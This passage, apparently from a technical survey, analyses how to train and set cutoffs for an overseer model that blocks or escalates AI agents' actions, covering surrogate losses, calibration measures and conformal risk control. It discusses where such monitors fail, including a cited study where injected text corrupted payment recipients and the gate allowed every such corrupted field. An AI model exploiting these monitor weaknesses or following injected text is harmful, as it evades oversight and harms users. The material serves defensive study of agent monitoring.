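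A model trained on the cost of its decisions can be badly wrong and receive no correction. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of choosing between options A and B, which have true costs of 0 and 1. A model that predicts costs of roughly 1 and 0 picks B. Small changes to those predictions don't change the choice, so gradient descent can't correct them.

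Developers get round this by training on a surrogate loss, which has a useful slope and leads, ideally, to the same decisions. Elmachtoub and Grigas propose one called SPO+:

(the largest value of (c − 2ĉ) × w over all possible w) + 2ĉ × w*(c) − c × w*(c).

The SPO loss jumps because it depends on w*(ĉ), the best decision for the prediction. SPO+ avoids this by taking a worst case over all decisions and using w*(c), the best decision for the true cost, which stays fixed during training. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that SPO+ is never smaller than the SPO loss and is convex in the prediction, so a linear model trained on it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

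For the gate, w lies between 0 and 1, and the formula becomes quite simple. If the action is harmless, then c = 1 and w*(c) = 0, so the last two terms are zero. If it is harmful, then c = −49 and w*(c) = 1, so they come to 2ĉ + 49. Working out the remaining term in each case gives

- max(0, 1 − 2ĉ) for a harmless action
- max(0, 49 + 2ĉ) for a harmful action.

A harmless action with ĉ = −0.2 has an SPO+ loss of 1.4. Raising ĉ to −0.1 lowers the loss to 1.2 even though the gate still blocks the action, so gradient descent has a direction to follow.

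It is the wrong direction for this gate. As long as ĉ is between −24.5 and 0.5, raising it by 0.1 lowers the training loss by 0.2 for each harmless action and raises the loss by 0.2 for each harmful one. Training therefore raises ĉ for any group in which fewer than half of the actions are harmful, until the gate allows the group. This puts the cutoff at 50% instead of 2%. Even an overseer that could tell all three groups apart would allow the 3% group, and its decisions would cost 775.

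This is consistent with the theory. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with an unrestricted model, SPO+ leads to the best decisions when the unknown cost varies continuously and symmetrically around its average. They also give examples where it fails because one of these conditions doesn't hold. Neither condition holds for the gate, because c can only be 1 or −49 and harm is rare.

The problem goes away if developers treat both errors as equally costly and count each harmful action 49 times instead. With equal costs, as Elmachtoub and Grigas show, SPO+ is the same as the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification. If s is the overseer's output and a positive s means blocking, the weighted hinge loss is

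- max(0, 1 + s) for a harmless action
- 49 × max(0, 1 − s) for a harmful action.

Between −1 and 1, raising s by 0.1 now lowers the loss by 4.9 on each harmful action and raises it by 0.1 on each harmless one. Training therefore raises s when 49p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 2%. Each group ends up at s = 1 or s = −1, where a false alarm adds 2 to the loss and a miss adds 98, twice their costs. Model A's grouping of the actions therefore has a loss of 1,550 and model B's has a loss of 1,250, so training on this loss would favor model B. Minimizing this loss also gives the tilted line in Finocchiaro and colleagues' example.

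Other surrogates change the decision or the loss in different ways.

**Perturbed decisions.** Mandi and colleagues describe methods that add random noise to the prediction many times and average the resulting decisions. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the overseer's score for the 3% group rises from 1.5% to 1.6%, it blocks the group 34% of the time instead of 31%, and the group's expected cost falls from 395 to 389. Gradient descent therefore raises the score. Less noise brings the average closer to the gate's real behaviour but makes the estimated gradients less stable.

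Gupta and Huang's surrogate replaces the jump in a two-way decision with a ramp whose width the developer chooses. Unlike SPO+, the ramp levels off, so the penalty for a prediction that is far too low never exceeds the cost of the wrong decision it causes. With costs of 1 and 49, this keeps the cutoff at 2% without reweighting. But the ramp isn't convex, so training may settle on a solution that isn't the best.

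Shah and colleagues learn a loss function for the decision problem before training the model. For each training example, they try predictions near the true value, calculate how bad the resulting decisions would be, and fit a simple convex function to the results, such as squared error with different weights for overestimates and underestimates. The method assumes that good predictions lie close to the true value, which is more plausible for a travel time than for a rare yes-or-no outcome. An action that turns out to be harmful has a true value of 1, but the best possible estimate of its probability of harm may have been 3%.

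### Weighting log loss

Developers can also keep log loss and use class weights, so that each harmful example counts 49 times. This may seem to ruin the scores as probabilities. But the distortion follows an exact formula. For actions with a true probability of harm p, the average weighted loss of a score p′ is

−49p × ln p′ − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p′).

It is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means that 49p/p′ = (1 − p)/(1 − p′). Solving for p′ gives

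p′ = 49p / (49p + 1 − p).

| True probability | 1% | 2% | 3% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score | 33.1% | 50% | 60.2% | 98.7% |

A true probability of 2% becomes a score of exactly 50%, so the gate can use the ordinary cutoff of one half. The formula p = p′/(49 − 48p′) recovers the original probability. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) proves this formula and its inverse for any weight, and shows that the weighting adds a constant to the log-odds, here ln 49, or about 3.9. *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning* (2022) proposes using the formula to restore calibration. Weighting by cost therefore does not in itself destroy the probabilities. But the formulas describe the ideal score, which a trained model may not reach, so *Memory Control Signals* still chooses its cutoff on held-out data.

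Weighted log loss doesn't solve the problem of limited capacity in the running example. Model A's merged group contains 15 harmful actions, which count as 735 after weighting, and 885 harmless ones. The best weighted score for the group is 735/1,620 = 45.4%, which gives a loss of 735 × 0.790 + 885 × 0.605 = 1,116. The 60% group adds 212, for a total of 1,328. Model B's total is higher, at 564 + 1,116 = 1,680.

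| Total loss | Model A | Model B | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 144 | 218 | A |
| Brier score | 38.75 | 63.04 | A |
| Log loss, harmful actions weighted 49 to 1 | 1,328 | 1,680 | A |
| Hinge loss, harmful actions weighted 49 to 1 | 1,550 | 1,250 | B |
| Cost of decisions | 775 | 625 | B |

The weighting shifts the emphasis towards low probabilities, but the weighted loss still rewards distinguishing 3% from 60%, which makes no difference to the gate. It must do so for users to recover probabilities across the whole range. Training with the hinge loss produces a better gate, but users can no longer recover those probabilities. Developers who say they train on costs may mean either loss, but the argument about limited capacity fully supports only the hinge loss.

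In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on a weighted loss can even make it do worse on that loss. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, with pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. When they instead trained networks without the weights and adjusted the predictions afterwards, the weighted loss was lower at every stage of training and in every run. They found a similar result for image classifiers built on a different kind of network.

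Their explanation is that a loss determines both how the model turns what it has learned into a score and how much the model gains by learning more. Heavy weights inflate the scores, which reduces the gain from learning more about uncertain cases. The experiments measured weighted loss, not the cost of decisions, and didn't test surrogates such as the hinge loss. But they show that developers can't assume that putting the costs into training is at least as good as applying them afterwards.

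### What the scores mean afterwards

Critics of decision-focused learning object that its predictions may be meaningless outside the decision the model was trained for. Elmachtoub and Grigas's own example supports this objection. Their model learns from 20 data points to choose the lower-cost of two roads, using a separate line to predict each road's cost. Any two lines that cross between x = 0.8 and x = 0.9 and rank the roads correctly on both sides have an SPO loss of zero on these data, even if neither line is close to the actual costs. The loss also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so multiplying them all by a thousand leaves it unchanged.

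If an overseer's outputs are all close to 1 or −1, they can't support the audits or estimates of misses that calibrated scores make possible.

Elmachtoub and Grigas reply that developers can combine the SPO loss with a prediction loss. In the running example, developers could add log loss to the cost of decisions. The combined loss would still favour model B as long as one unit of log loss counted for less than about two units of cost, because model B saves 150 in cost and adds 74 in log loss. Developers can also recalibrate the overseer after training. An overseer can both make the best decisions for its gate and have calibrated scores, as model B does.

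Neither remedy restores the distinction missing from model B's scores. Model B scores both a command with a 3% chance of harm and one with a 60% chance at 17.25%, which is of little use to anyone whose cutoff lies between 3% and 60%.

The other common objection is that developers have to know the costs before they train. Finocchiaro and colleagues prove an advantage for cost-specific training, but they accept that it gives up the ability to adapt one model's predictions to many decision-makers.

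Defenders can answer that two-stage training needs the same costs, only later, because someone must choose a cutoff before a gate can block anything. They also don't need to know the costs exactly, because model B makes the best possible decisions whenever a miss is between about 32 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm. This is a good answer for a company that trains an overseer for its own use, but a weaker one for a developer that sells the same overseer to customers with very different amounts at stake.

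### Learning when to ask a person

Learning to defer extends the same idea to a gate that can also send actions to a human reviewer. Developers train one model to judge actions and to choose which ones to hand over, using data that include the reviewer's past decisions and the outcomes. The training loss counts the model's errors when the model decides, and the reviewer's time and errors when the reviewer decides.

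This goes further than the rule from *Act or Escalate?*, which compares the chance of an error with a fixed cost of escalating. A reviewer may be good at judging some actions and bad at others. Suppose half of the 3% group are short commands, where the reviewer catches all harm, and the other half are long scripts, where the reviewer catches only half of it. Each review costs 0.4, and the reviewer never rejects a harmless action. Each half of the group contains 150 actions, of which 4.5 are harmful on average.

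| Response | Cost for 150 short commands | Cost for 150 long scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 220.5 | 220.5 |
| Block | 145.5 | 145.5 |
| Ask the reviewer | 60 | 170.25 |

The gate should send the short commands to the reviewer and block the long scripts, for a total cost of 205.5. An overseer that predicts only the chance of harm would correctly score both halves at 3%, so the gate would have to treat them the same way. Its best option would be to send everything to the reviewer, for a total cost of 230.25.

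Supporters of two-stage training can instead train a second model to predict the reviewer's errors, and then have the gate compare the three expected costs. If both models were accurate enough, the gate would make the same decisions as one trained jointly. The argument for joint training is again that a model has limited capacity. If it hands short commands to the reviewer, it doesn't need to learn which of them are harmful and can use that capacity for the scripts.

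Joint training also shares the difficulties of other decision-focused learning. The model either hands an action to a reviewer or doesn't, so the loss has no useful gradient and developers need a surrogate loss. The model also learns one reviewer's strengths, so it may send the wrong actions to a different reviewer.

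## The case for calibrating only where decisions depend on it

Log loss and decision loss both measure the loss that results from decisions. Decision loss measures it at one cutoff, while log loss averages it over every possible cutoff. Developers can also average over only the cutoffs that someone might plausibly use, which is an option between the two. On this view, the choice between calibration and decisions is a matter of degree.

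### Scoring rules as averages over cutoffs

Schneider and colleagues trace the result behind this view to Savage (1971) and Schervish (1989). *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) states it, under mild conditions, for every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no outcomes.

To see how this works, scale the costs of the two errors so that they add up to 1. A gate with a cutoff of c then pays c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. Suppose that an action with a score of p turns out harmful. Every gate with a cutoff above p allowed it and pays 1 − c, while every gate with a lower cutoff blocked it and pays nothing. If the cutoff c has a weight of w(c), the weighted total is

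the integral of (1 − c) × w(c) from c = p to c = 1.

With a constant weight of 2, this total is (1 − p)², the Brier score. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), it is −ln p, the log loss. If the action turns out harmless, each gate with a cutoff below p incurs a loss of c, and the same two weights give totals of p² and −ln(1 − p).

At a cutoff of 2%, the Brier score gives decisions a weight of 2 and log loss gives them a weight of about 51, but the two scores use different scales, so these weights can't be compared directly. Log loss weights decisions at a 2% cutoff about 13 times as heavily as decisions at a 50% cutoff, while the Brier score weights both equally.

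Neither weighting is enough to favour model B, the two-score overseer that makes the better decisions in the running example. Model B separates the 1% group from the 3% group, so it makes better decisions than model A at cutoffs between 1% and 3%. Model A separates the 3% group from the 60% group, so it makes better decisions at cutoffs between 3% and 60%. The two do equally well at all other cutoffs. Model B's advantage in the lower range contributes 2.3 to the difference in log loss, while model A's advantage in the upper range contributes 76.2, a ratio of about 1 to 34. For the Brier score, the ratio is about 1 to 300.

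### Narrowing the range

Developers who know roughly what a miss costs can put all the weight on a narrower range of cutoffs. The table gives each model's average cost with equal weight on every cutoff in the range. The costs of a miss and a false alarm always add up to 50, so the last row matches the running example.

| Cutoffs covered | Model A | Model B | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 969 | 1,576 | A |
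| 0% to 10% | 750 | 1,098 | A |
| 1% to 5% | 763 | 788 | A |
| 1% to 4% | 748 | 706 | B |
| 2% only | 775 | 625 | B |

The first row is the Brier score multiplied by a constant, and the last is the loss from decisions at a single cutoff. If the range of cutoffs starts at 1%, model B scores better when the upper end is below about 4.6%. A company that considers a miss between 24 and 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to cutoffs from 4% down to 1%, therefore knows enough to choose model B.

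Narrowing the range also makes the loss harder to train on. The weighted loss changes with the score p at a rate of w(p) × (p − y), where y is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, so the correction to a score is proportional to the weight at that score. If all the weight lies between 1% and 4%, a harmful action with a score of 0.5% produces no correction, even though every gate in the range wrongly allows it. Decision loss is hard to train on because it is flat in the same way, but for more actions. A weight that tapers off below 1% instead of stopping there would still correct the score, though only weakly.

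### Which metrics track the cost of decisions

Developers also have to choose between trained overseers, often before they know who will use them. Schneider and colleagues studied which metrics suit this choice. They call a metric decision-aligned with a family of decisions if, for some weighting of those decisions, it ranks any two sets of predictions in the same order as their average loss, ties included. For yes-or-no decisions, log loss and the Brier score meet this condition. Accuracy does too, with all the weight on decisions that use a 50% probability cutoff.

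Expected calibration error does not match the total cost of a gate's decisions under any weighting. That cost is a sum over separate actions, so the effect of changing one action's score can't depend on the other scores, as it can with calibration error. Suppose a bin holds twenty actions, one of them harmful, so the observed rate of harm is 5%. If nineteen of the scores add up to 96%, raising the twentieth from 4% to 8% moves the bin's average from 5% to 5.2% and creates an error. If the nineteen add up to 92%, the same change moves the average from 4.8% to 5% and removes an error.

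Schneider and colleagues instead propose choosing a plausible weighting of the decisions and reporting the average cost under it. For yes-or-no decisions, their default weighting peaks at a cutoff of 10%. To test this approach, they trained ten kinds of classifier on each of five standard data sets and compared how each metric ranked the classifiers with rankings based on the actual cost of decisions. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

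| Metric | Lowest median agreement on any data set | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Brier score | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Cost averaged over plausible cutoffs | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Their metric did better than log loss on all five data sets, by 0.07 to 0.15. Some of this advantage comes from the design, because they drew the test cutoffs from the same weighting that the metric uses. The result for calibration error is more informative, since it tracked costs worse than log loss did on every data set.

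They also tried three practical problems that matched their weightings less closely. Credit approval is the closest of these to a gate, and the cost of each error, and so the cutoff, differs from customer to customer. On that problem, their metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the actual payoffs, even though the cutoffs in one of the two data sets were far from those the metric assumes.

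In another, a wind farm operator has to sell electricity a day ahead and should hold back when the forecast is too uncertain. The median agreement with actual profits was −0.24 for expected calibration error, −0.16 for log loss and 0.16 for Schneider and colleagues' two metrics, which they describe as the only ones with stable positive agreement. But the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for the better of the two was −0.11 to 0.42, and the ranges for calibration error and log loss also included zero. The test covered one wind farm in one month, so it is weak evidence for any of the metrics.

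### When the cutoff really is extreme

Schneider and colleagues call the weighting behind log loss "pathological" because it emphasizes cutoffs near 0% and 100%, where one kind of error hardly matters and a trivial policy, such as blocking everything, is good enough.

A gate that guards against serious harm has a cutoff near zero, but it may still need to separate safer actions from riskier ones. In the running example, blocking everything gives a loss of 925, compared with 625 for the best policy. Blocking everything is best only at cutoffs below 1%, because even the safest group has a 1% chance of harm. If most actions had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing harm, even a cutoff of 0.1% could usefully separate them from riskier ones. Whether a cutoff is extreme depends on how the chances of harm are distributed as well as how close it is to zero.

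For this gate, their default weighting is worse than log loss. Only about 2% of its weight lies below a cutoff of 2%. In the earlier comparison of models A and B, it gives the range where model A is better about 370 times as much weight as the range where model B is better, compared with 34 times for log loss. Moving the peak to 2% helps but doesn't remove the problem. A Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 50, which is from the same family and peaks at 2%, still has more than half of its weight above 3% and favours model A by about 6 to 1.

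This argument counts against the default weighting but not the method, because Schneider and colleagues advise people to fit the weighting to their own situation. They also report that the metric still works well when the real cutoffs differ from the assumed ones. Their evidence includes the credit data set with unusual cutoffs. But their systematic test only moved the peak up, to 20%, 50% and 90%, so it provides little evidence about a gate whose cutoff is lower than they assumed.

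Their criticism is stronger for probabilities well below the cutoff. Log loss gives cutoffs between 0.002% and 0.02% almost exactly as much weight as those between 0.2% and 2%. Distinguishing a 0.002% chance of harm from a 0.02% chance makes no difference to decisions at a gate with a 2% cutoff, but it can lower an overseer's log loss. Developers who compare overseers by log loss should therefore check which range of probabilities an improvement comes from.

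### Calibration on each side of the cutoff

Developers can also keep the usual training loss and require less of the scores. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines decision calibration with respect to a chosen set of losses. For anyone with a loss in the set, the average loss they calculate from the predictions must equal the average loss they actually incur. This must hold for every decision rule that would be best for some loss in the set if the predictions were true. If the set contains every possible loss, decision calibration is the same as ordinary calibration.

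*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) requires predictions to be right only on average among the cases that lead to the same decision. For a gate with one cutoff, the average score of the allowed actions must equal the share of them that are harmful, and the same must hold for the blocked actions.

Suppose an overseer scores the three groups in the running example at 1%, 10% and 39%. With a 2% cutoff, the gate allows the first group, where the score is correct. It blocks the other two, whose average score is (300 × 10% + 100 × 39%)/400 = 17.25%. Of those 400 actions, 69 are harmful, which is also 17.25%. The overseer is therefore decision calibrated for this gate, although it scores the second group at 10% when its true rate is 3%. The gate makes the best possible decisions, and its developers can correctly predict the cost of 625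 from the scores.

The same scores lead to a bad decision at a company with a cutoff of 5%, for which a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The company blocks the group with an actual rate of 3% because that group's score is 10%. This results in 6 misses and 331 false alarms, for a total loss of 6 × 19 + 331 = 445, counting each false alarm as 1. Allowing the group would have resulted in 15 misses and 40 false alarms, for a loss of 15 × 19 + 40 = 325.

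The predicted costs wouldn't alert the company to the error, because the scores also predict the 445 correctly. Zhao and colleagues prove that people who trust decision-calibrated predictions can't do better by switching to another decision rule, but the proof covers only rules that suit some loss in the chosen set. Adding the 5% cutoff to the set wouldn't expose the error, since cutoffs of 2% and 5% divide these actions the same way. Adding a 20% cutoff would expose it, because a gate with that cutoff would allow 900 actions with an average score of 4%, of which only 1.67% are harmful. Developers who want to serve a range of customers therefore need to check more cutoffs than those customers use, and the more they check, the closer they come to requiring ordinary calibration.

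In return, they need less data, because they can estimate two averages from far fewer labelled actions than they would need to estimate a rate of harm for every score. The difference is much larger when a model predicts which of many outcomes will occur. An overseer might do this to distinguish between data loss, leaked passwords and other kinds of harm. The data needed to check full calibration can then grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration avoids this growth if people choose between a limited number of actions. Their algorithm for recalibrating an existing model led to better decisions and better estimates of loss than earlier recalibration methods on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

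Tang and colleagues found that the amount of data needed to check decision calibration can again become very large if the loss depends on the outcome in a complicated way, as when one large theft is worse than many small ones with the same total. They avoid the problem by assuming that people respond gradually, so that a small change in the prediction makes an action slightly more or less likely instead of switching the decision. The problem doesn't arise if the only outcomes are harm and no harm.

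### A guarantee for every decision

A developer who doesn't know how bad each kind of error is for the customers may want a limit on how much any of them could lose by trusting the scores. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) introduced a measure of this called calibration decision loss. It is the most that anyone could gain, in any decision problem with payoffs between 0 and 1, by replacing each score with the true rate of harm at that score before deciding, instead of taking the scores at face value.

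The inflated overseer scores the three groups at 10%, 20% and 90%. At a 2% cutoff, trusting these scores leads to a loss of 925 instead of 625. If losses are scaled so that a miss counts as 1, the extra loss is 300/49 in total, or about 0.006 per action. At a cutoff just below 10%, where a miss is about 9 times as bad as a false alarm, the gate still blocks everything, and the loss is 925 instead of 175. On the same scale, the extra loss is about 750/9 in total, or 0.083 per action, which is the worst case for any gate that can only allow or block. A company that knows its cutoff is 2% would find this limit far too pessimistic.

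Hu and Wu contrast their measure with U-calibration error, an earlier and weaker measure that compares the payoff only with that of the best fixed response. At the 2% cutoff, the inflated overseer's gate blocks everything, which is also the best fixed response. U-calibration error therefore shows no loss at this cutoff, even though correcting the scores would save 300.

*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) calls calibration decision loss "actionable" because a low value guarantees that everyone can safely trust the scores. Some other measures of calibration don't guarantee this. In *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025) give the example of a forecast that puts the chance of rain at 50.01% on half of all days, when it never rains, and at 49.99% on the other half, when it always does. This is within 0.01 percentage points of a calibrated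 forecast of 50% every day, but anyone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% will make the wrong choice every day.

Hartline and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the predictions. In their example, enough noise would put the forecast above 50% on about half of the rainy days and half of the dry ones, so the umbrella carrier would be wrong half the time instead of always. In general, if the predictions are on average within ε of calibrated ones, adding the right noise limits calibration decision loss to a multiple of √ε. They prove that no other method of adjusting predictions one at a time can guarantee a better rate. If a gate used noisy predictions, though, a command it had just blocked might get through on a second try.

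Gopalan and colleagues prove that calibration decision loss also can't be estimated for an arbitrary model, even roughly, from any finite number of labelled examples. If the scores can take any value, almost every action has its own score. When about half the actions in a sample are harmful, with no visible pattern, the chance of harm might be 50% at every score, or it might jump between 0% and 100% from one score to the next. No sample can rule out the second possibility, in which correcting the scores would help greatly.

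They show that the problem becomes manageable if the corrections considered never reverse the order of the scores. Developers can then check the simpler condition that the scores within any interval add up to roughly the number of harmful actions in it. A small gap in every interval guarantees a small loss relative to these corrections. However, the check can miss losses caused by a wrong ranking. For the overseer that swaps the 1% and 3% groups, the restricted measure leaves out 150 of the avoidable loss at the 2% cutoff.

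Omniprediction is a more ambitious goal. An omnipredictor is a single model that, for every loss in a large family, does at least as well as the best model for that loss in some comparison class, even if the best model differs from loss to loss. Gopalan and Hu describe a guarantee of this kind for multicalibration. Gopalan and colleagues have a narrower result for isotonic regression, where the comparison class contains only functions that preserve the order of the scores.

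Omniprediction doesn't remove the need to choose between models A and B, because neither is an omnipredictor for the pair. Model B is better at cutoffs between 1% and 3%, and model A is better between 3% and 60%. An overseer has to tell all three groups apart to match the better model at every cutoff, and a model with only two scores can't do that. Developers could run both models on each action and look up the rate of harm for each combination of scores. The combinations would identify all three groups, but the gate would need to run two overseers before every command.

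## The case for setting the cutoff from a limit on harm

Calibrated probabilities, decision losses and averages over plausible cutoffs all require at least a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. An operator who can't give one may still be able to say how much harm is acceptable, such as one harmful action in 200. The operator can then use labelled actions to find the most permissive cutoff that stays within this limit. The overseer's scores only have to rank the actions, and misses and false alarms are not weighed against each other in training.

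The idea is old in statistics. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes its classic form, Neyman-Pearson classification. This method picks the classifier with the fewest false alarms among those that miss no more than a set share of the positive cases.

### Choosing the cutoff

A newer method, conformal risk control, works with any overseer and gives a guarantee even for a small sample. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for any loss that has an upper bound and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. For a gate, the loss on each action is 1 if the gate allows a harmful action and 0 otherwise. Lowering the cutoff never raises this loss, so the method applies.

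The operator collects n actions from outside the overseer's training data, finds out which were harmful, and scores them all. For each possible cutoff, the operator counts the harmful actions that the gate would allow, and then picks the highest cutoff at which

(harmful actions allowed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit.

Suppose n is 1,000 and the limit is 0.5%. Letting through four harmful actions gives 5/1,001, just under 0.5%, and letting through five gives 6/1,001, about 0.6%. The gate may therefore let through at most four of the harmful actions in the sample.

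The added 1 counts the next action, whose outcome nobody knows yet, as harmful and allowed. This matters most in small samples. With 198 labelled actions, the left-hand side is at least 1/199, or 0.503%, which is over the limit even if the gate allows no harmful actions. With fewer than 199 labelled actions, no cutoff qualifies, and the gate has to block everything.

To see why the method works, suppose we knew the outcomes of all n + 1 actions, meaning the n labelled ones and the next one. We could then pick the highest cutoff at which the harmful actions allowed make up no more than 0.5% of the n + 1. The operator's real cutoff is never higher than this one, because the operator sets it as if the next action will be harmful and allowed. If the data are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 actions is equally likely, the next action is equally likely to be any of them. The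 chance that it is harmful and allowed is therefore at most 0.5%.

### What the guarantee covers

That 0.5% is an average over possible samples of labelled actions as well as over the next action. An operator draws only one sample and uses the resulting cutoff on many thousands of actions, and some samples lead by chance to a cutoff that is too high. With 1,000 labelled actions, no tied scores and a base rate above 0.5%, about 44% of samples will produce a cutoff that lets through more than 0.5% harm. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) similarly argues that an average over a pooled population is the wrong target for a single deployment.

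*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) distinguishes this control on average from control with high probability. An operator who wants to be 95% sure that the cutoff keeps harm below 0.5% can let through only one harmful action in the sample of 1,000, rather than the four allowed by control on average, and needs at least 598 labelled actions to set any cutoff. Neither guarantee holds if the agent starts proposing actions unlike those in the sample.

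### A gate for phone agents

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control in *CORA* to agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. Their overseer is a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, with a small added component that outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its input is the user's goal, the recent history, the current screen and the proposed action. They train it on data in which about half of the actions are harmful, using a log loss that gives harmful actions three times the weight. This training makes the scores far too high to serve as probabilities of harm in normal use, but the method relies only on their order. When a score is above the cutoff, a second model decides whether to stop, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider.

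In a test on 1,075 actions with a limit of 5%, the method chose a cutoff of 0.952. The gate ran 89.95% of the actions, and 2.42% of all actions were harmful and ran, well within the limit. A fixed cutoff of 0.5 ran 85.77% of the actions, with 0.56% harm. Feng and colleagues prefer the higher cutoff because more actions run without interruption. But their percentages imply that it let through 45 more actions, 20 of them harmful. That is worthwhile only if running a harmful action is less than 1.25 times as bad as interrupting a harmless one, which is hard to believe for mistaken payments and leaked messages. The limit was too loose, and the method looks for the most permissive cutoff that meets it.

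They also ran the full system on 300 phone tasks, half of which they designed to involve harm.

| | Steps that ran | Harmful steps that ran, as a share of all steps | As a share of steps that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 72.22% | 1.79% | 2.48% |
| Agent with CORA | 89.69% | 2.19% | 2.44% |

The agent got more done with CORA, but each step that ran was about as likely to be harmful as before.

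The guarantee also covers only the gate's own decisions. In a separate test of the second model, at the same cutoff of 0.952, 5.67% of actions were harmful and ran, over the 5% limit. More actions ran in that test (93.30%), probably because the second model released some that the gate had stopped.

### Limiting false alarms instead

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to limit false alarms. Its overseer follows an agent through a whole task and scores every step. To set a cutoff, the researchers take only safe runs and record the highest score in each. With 99 safe runs and a limit of 5%, the cutoff would be the 95th lowest of these peaks. If the next safe run resembles the others, it has a 5% chance of setting off any alarm during the task.

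This requires no examples of harm, but it gives no guarantee about how many harms the monitor misses. *ConfGuard* (2026) sets a similar limit for agents that monitor industrial machinery, because operators switch off monitors that raise too many false alarms. It also notes that a weak model still stays within the limit but detects less.

Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's cutoffs on one benchmark and used them unchanged on three others. DreamGuard interrupted 3.7% of safe runs on the first benchmark and 9.8%, 13.6% and 29.4% on the others, where it also missed between 23% and 26% of the unsafe runs. For a live test, Lin and colleagues set the false-alarm limit at 60%, yet the agent completed 90% of its harmless tasks, compared with 94% without DreamGuard. A limit that far from the observed effect is a setting to tune, and is of little use for predicting how often users will be interrupted.

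### Harm as a share of what

The best policy in the running example allows the 600 actions in the 1% group, six of which are harmful. An operator could express this amount of harm in three ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all actions that are harmful and allowed | 6/1,000 | 0.6% |
| Share of allowed actions that are harmful | 6/600 | 1% |
| Share of harmful actions that the gate allows | 6/75 | 8% |

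CORA limits harm as a share of all actions, including those the gate blocks, although Feng and colleagues say a 1% limit means that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The gap between the two shares grows as the gate blocks more actions. If it allows only 100 of 1,000 actions and five of those are harmful, harm is 0.5% of all actions but 5% of the allowed ones.

People who rely on the gate may care more about the chance that an allowed action is harmful. This is harder to limit, because a stricter cutoff can increase it. If the overseer swaps the scores of the 1% and 3% groups and the gate allows both, 15 of 900 allowed actions are harmful, or 1.67%. If a lower cutoff allows only the group with the lower score, which is now the 3% group, 9 of 300 are harmful. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail badly when the loss can rise as the cutoff gets stricter.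 *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) provides a guarantee for this case, with a margin that is small if removing one labelled action barely moves the cutoff.

The effect of a limit on harm as a share of all actions also depends on the base rate. If only 0.3% of actions are harmful, a gate that allows everything meets a 0.5% limit. For a coding agent that rarely does damage, the limit has to be far lower to have any effect, and a limit of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 labelled actions. Limiting the share of harmful actions that get through avoids this problem, but then only harmful labelled actions count, and those are scarce.

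An overall limit can also hide failures among rare, dangerous actions. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which text that an agent reads changes part of its next command, such as the recipient of a payment or the body of an email. On one benchmark, with an overall limit of 10%, only 2.9% of all fields were both corrupted and allowed, but the gate allowed every corrupted field that determined where an action was directed. They propose a separate limit for each kind of field, which requires enough examples of each. A limit of 1% needs at least 99 examples, and they had at most 22 in a sample for passwords and other credentials.

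### When the limit and the costs disagree

Suppose the operator has 1,000 labelled actions that match the running example exactly, and an overseer that scores the groups at 1%, 3% and 60%. The table shows what the gate does under three limits on harm as a share of all actions, with a loss of 1 for a false alarm and 49 for a miss.

| Limit | Groups allowed | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
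| 0.5% | none | 0 | 925 | 925 |
| 1% | 1% | 6 | 331 | 625 |
| 2% | 1% and 3% | 15 | 40 | 775 |

Only the 1% limit leads to the lowest total loss. Under the 0.5% limit, the gate blocks everything, because even the safest group contains six harmful actions, more than the limit permits. If the overseer gave the actions in that group slightly different scores at random, the gate could allow about 500 of the 600, for a total loss of about 675. Compared with the best policy, it would raise 99 more false alarms to prevent one more miss. That is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 99 times as bad as a false alarm, about twice the stated ratio.

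The 2% limit has the opposite problem, since the gate allows the 3% group even though blocking it would cost less. An operator who has both a limit and a cost estimate can avoid this by calculating a cutoff from each and using the stricter one.

The best way to train the overseer also depends on the limit. Under the 1% limit, model A, which merges the 1% and 3% groups, has to block everything and raises 925 false alarms, while model B, which merges the 3% and 60% groups, raises only 331. Under the 2% limit, model A raises 40 and model B still raises 331. Developers of an overseer with limited capacity therefore need a rough idea of the limit before training, much as decision-focused learning requires a rough idea of the costs.

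### Meeting the limit with a poor ranking

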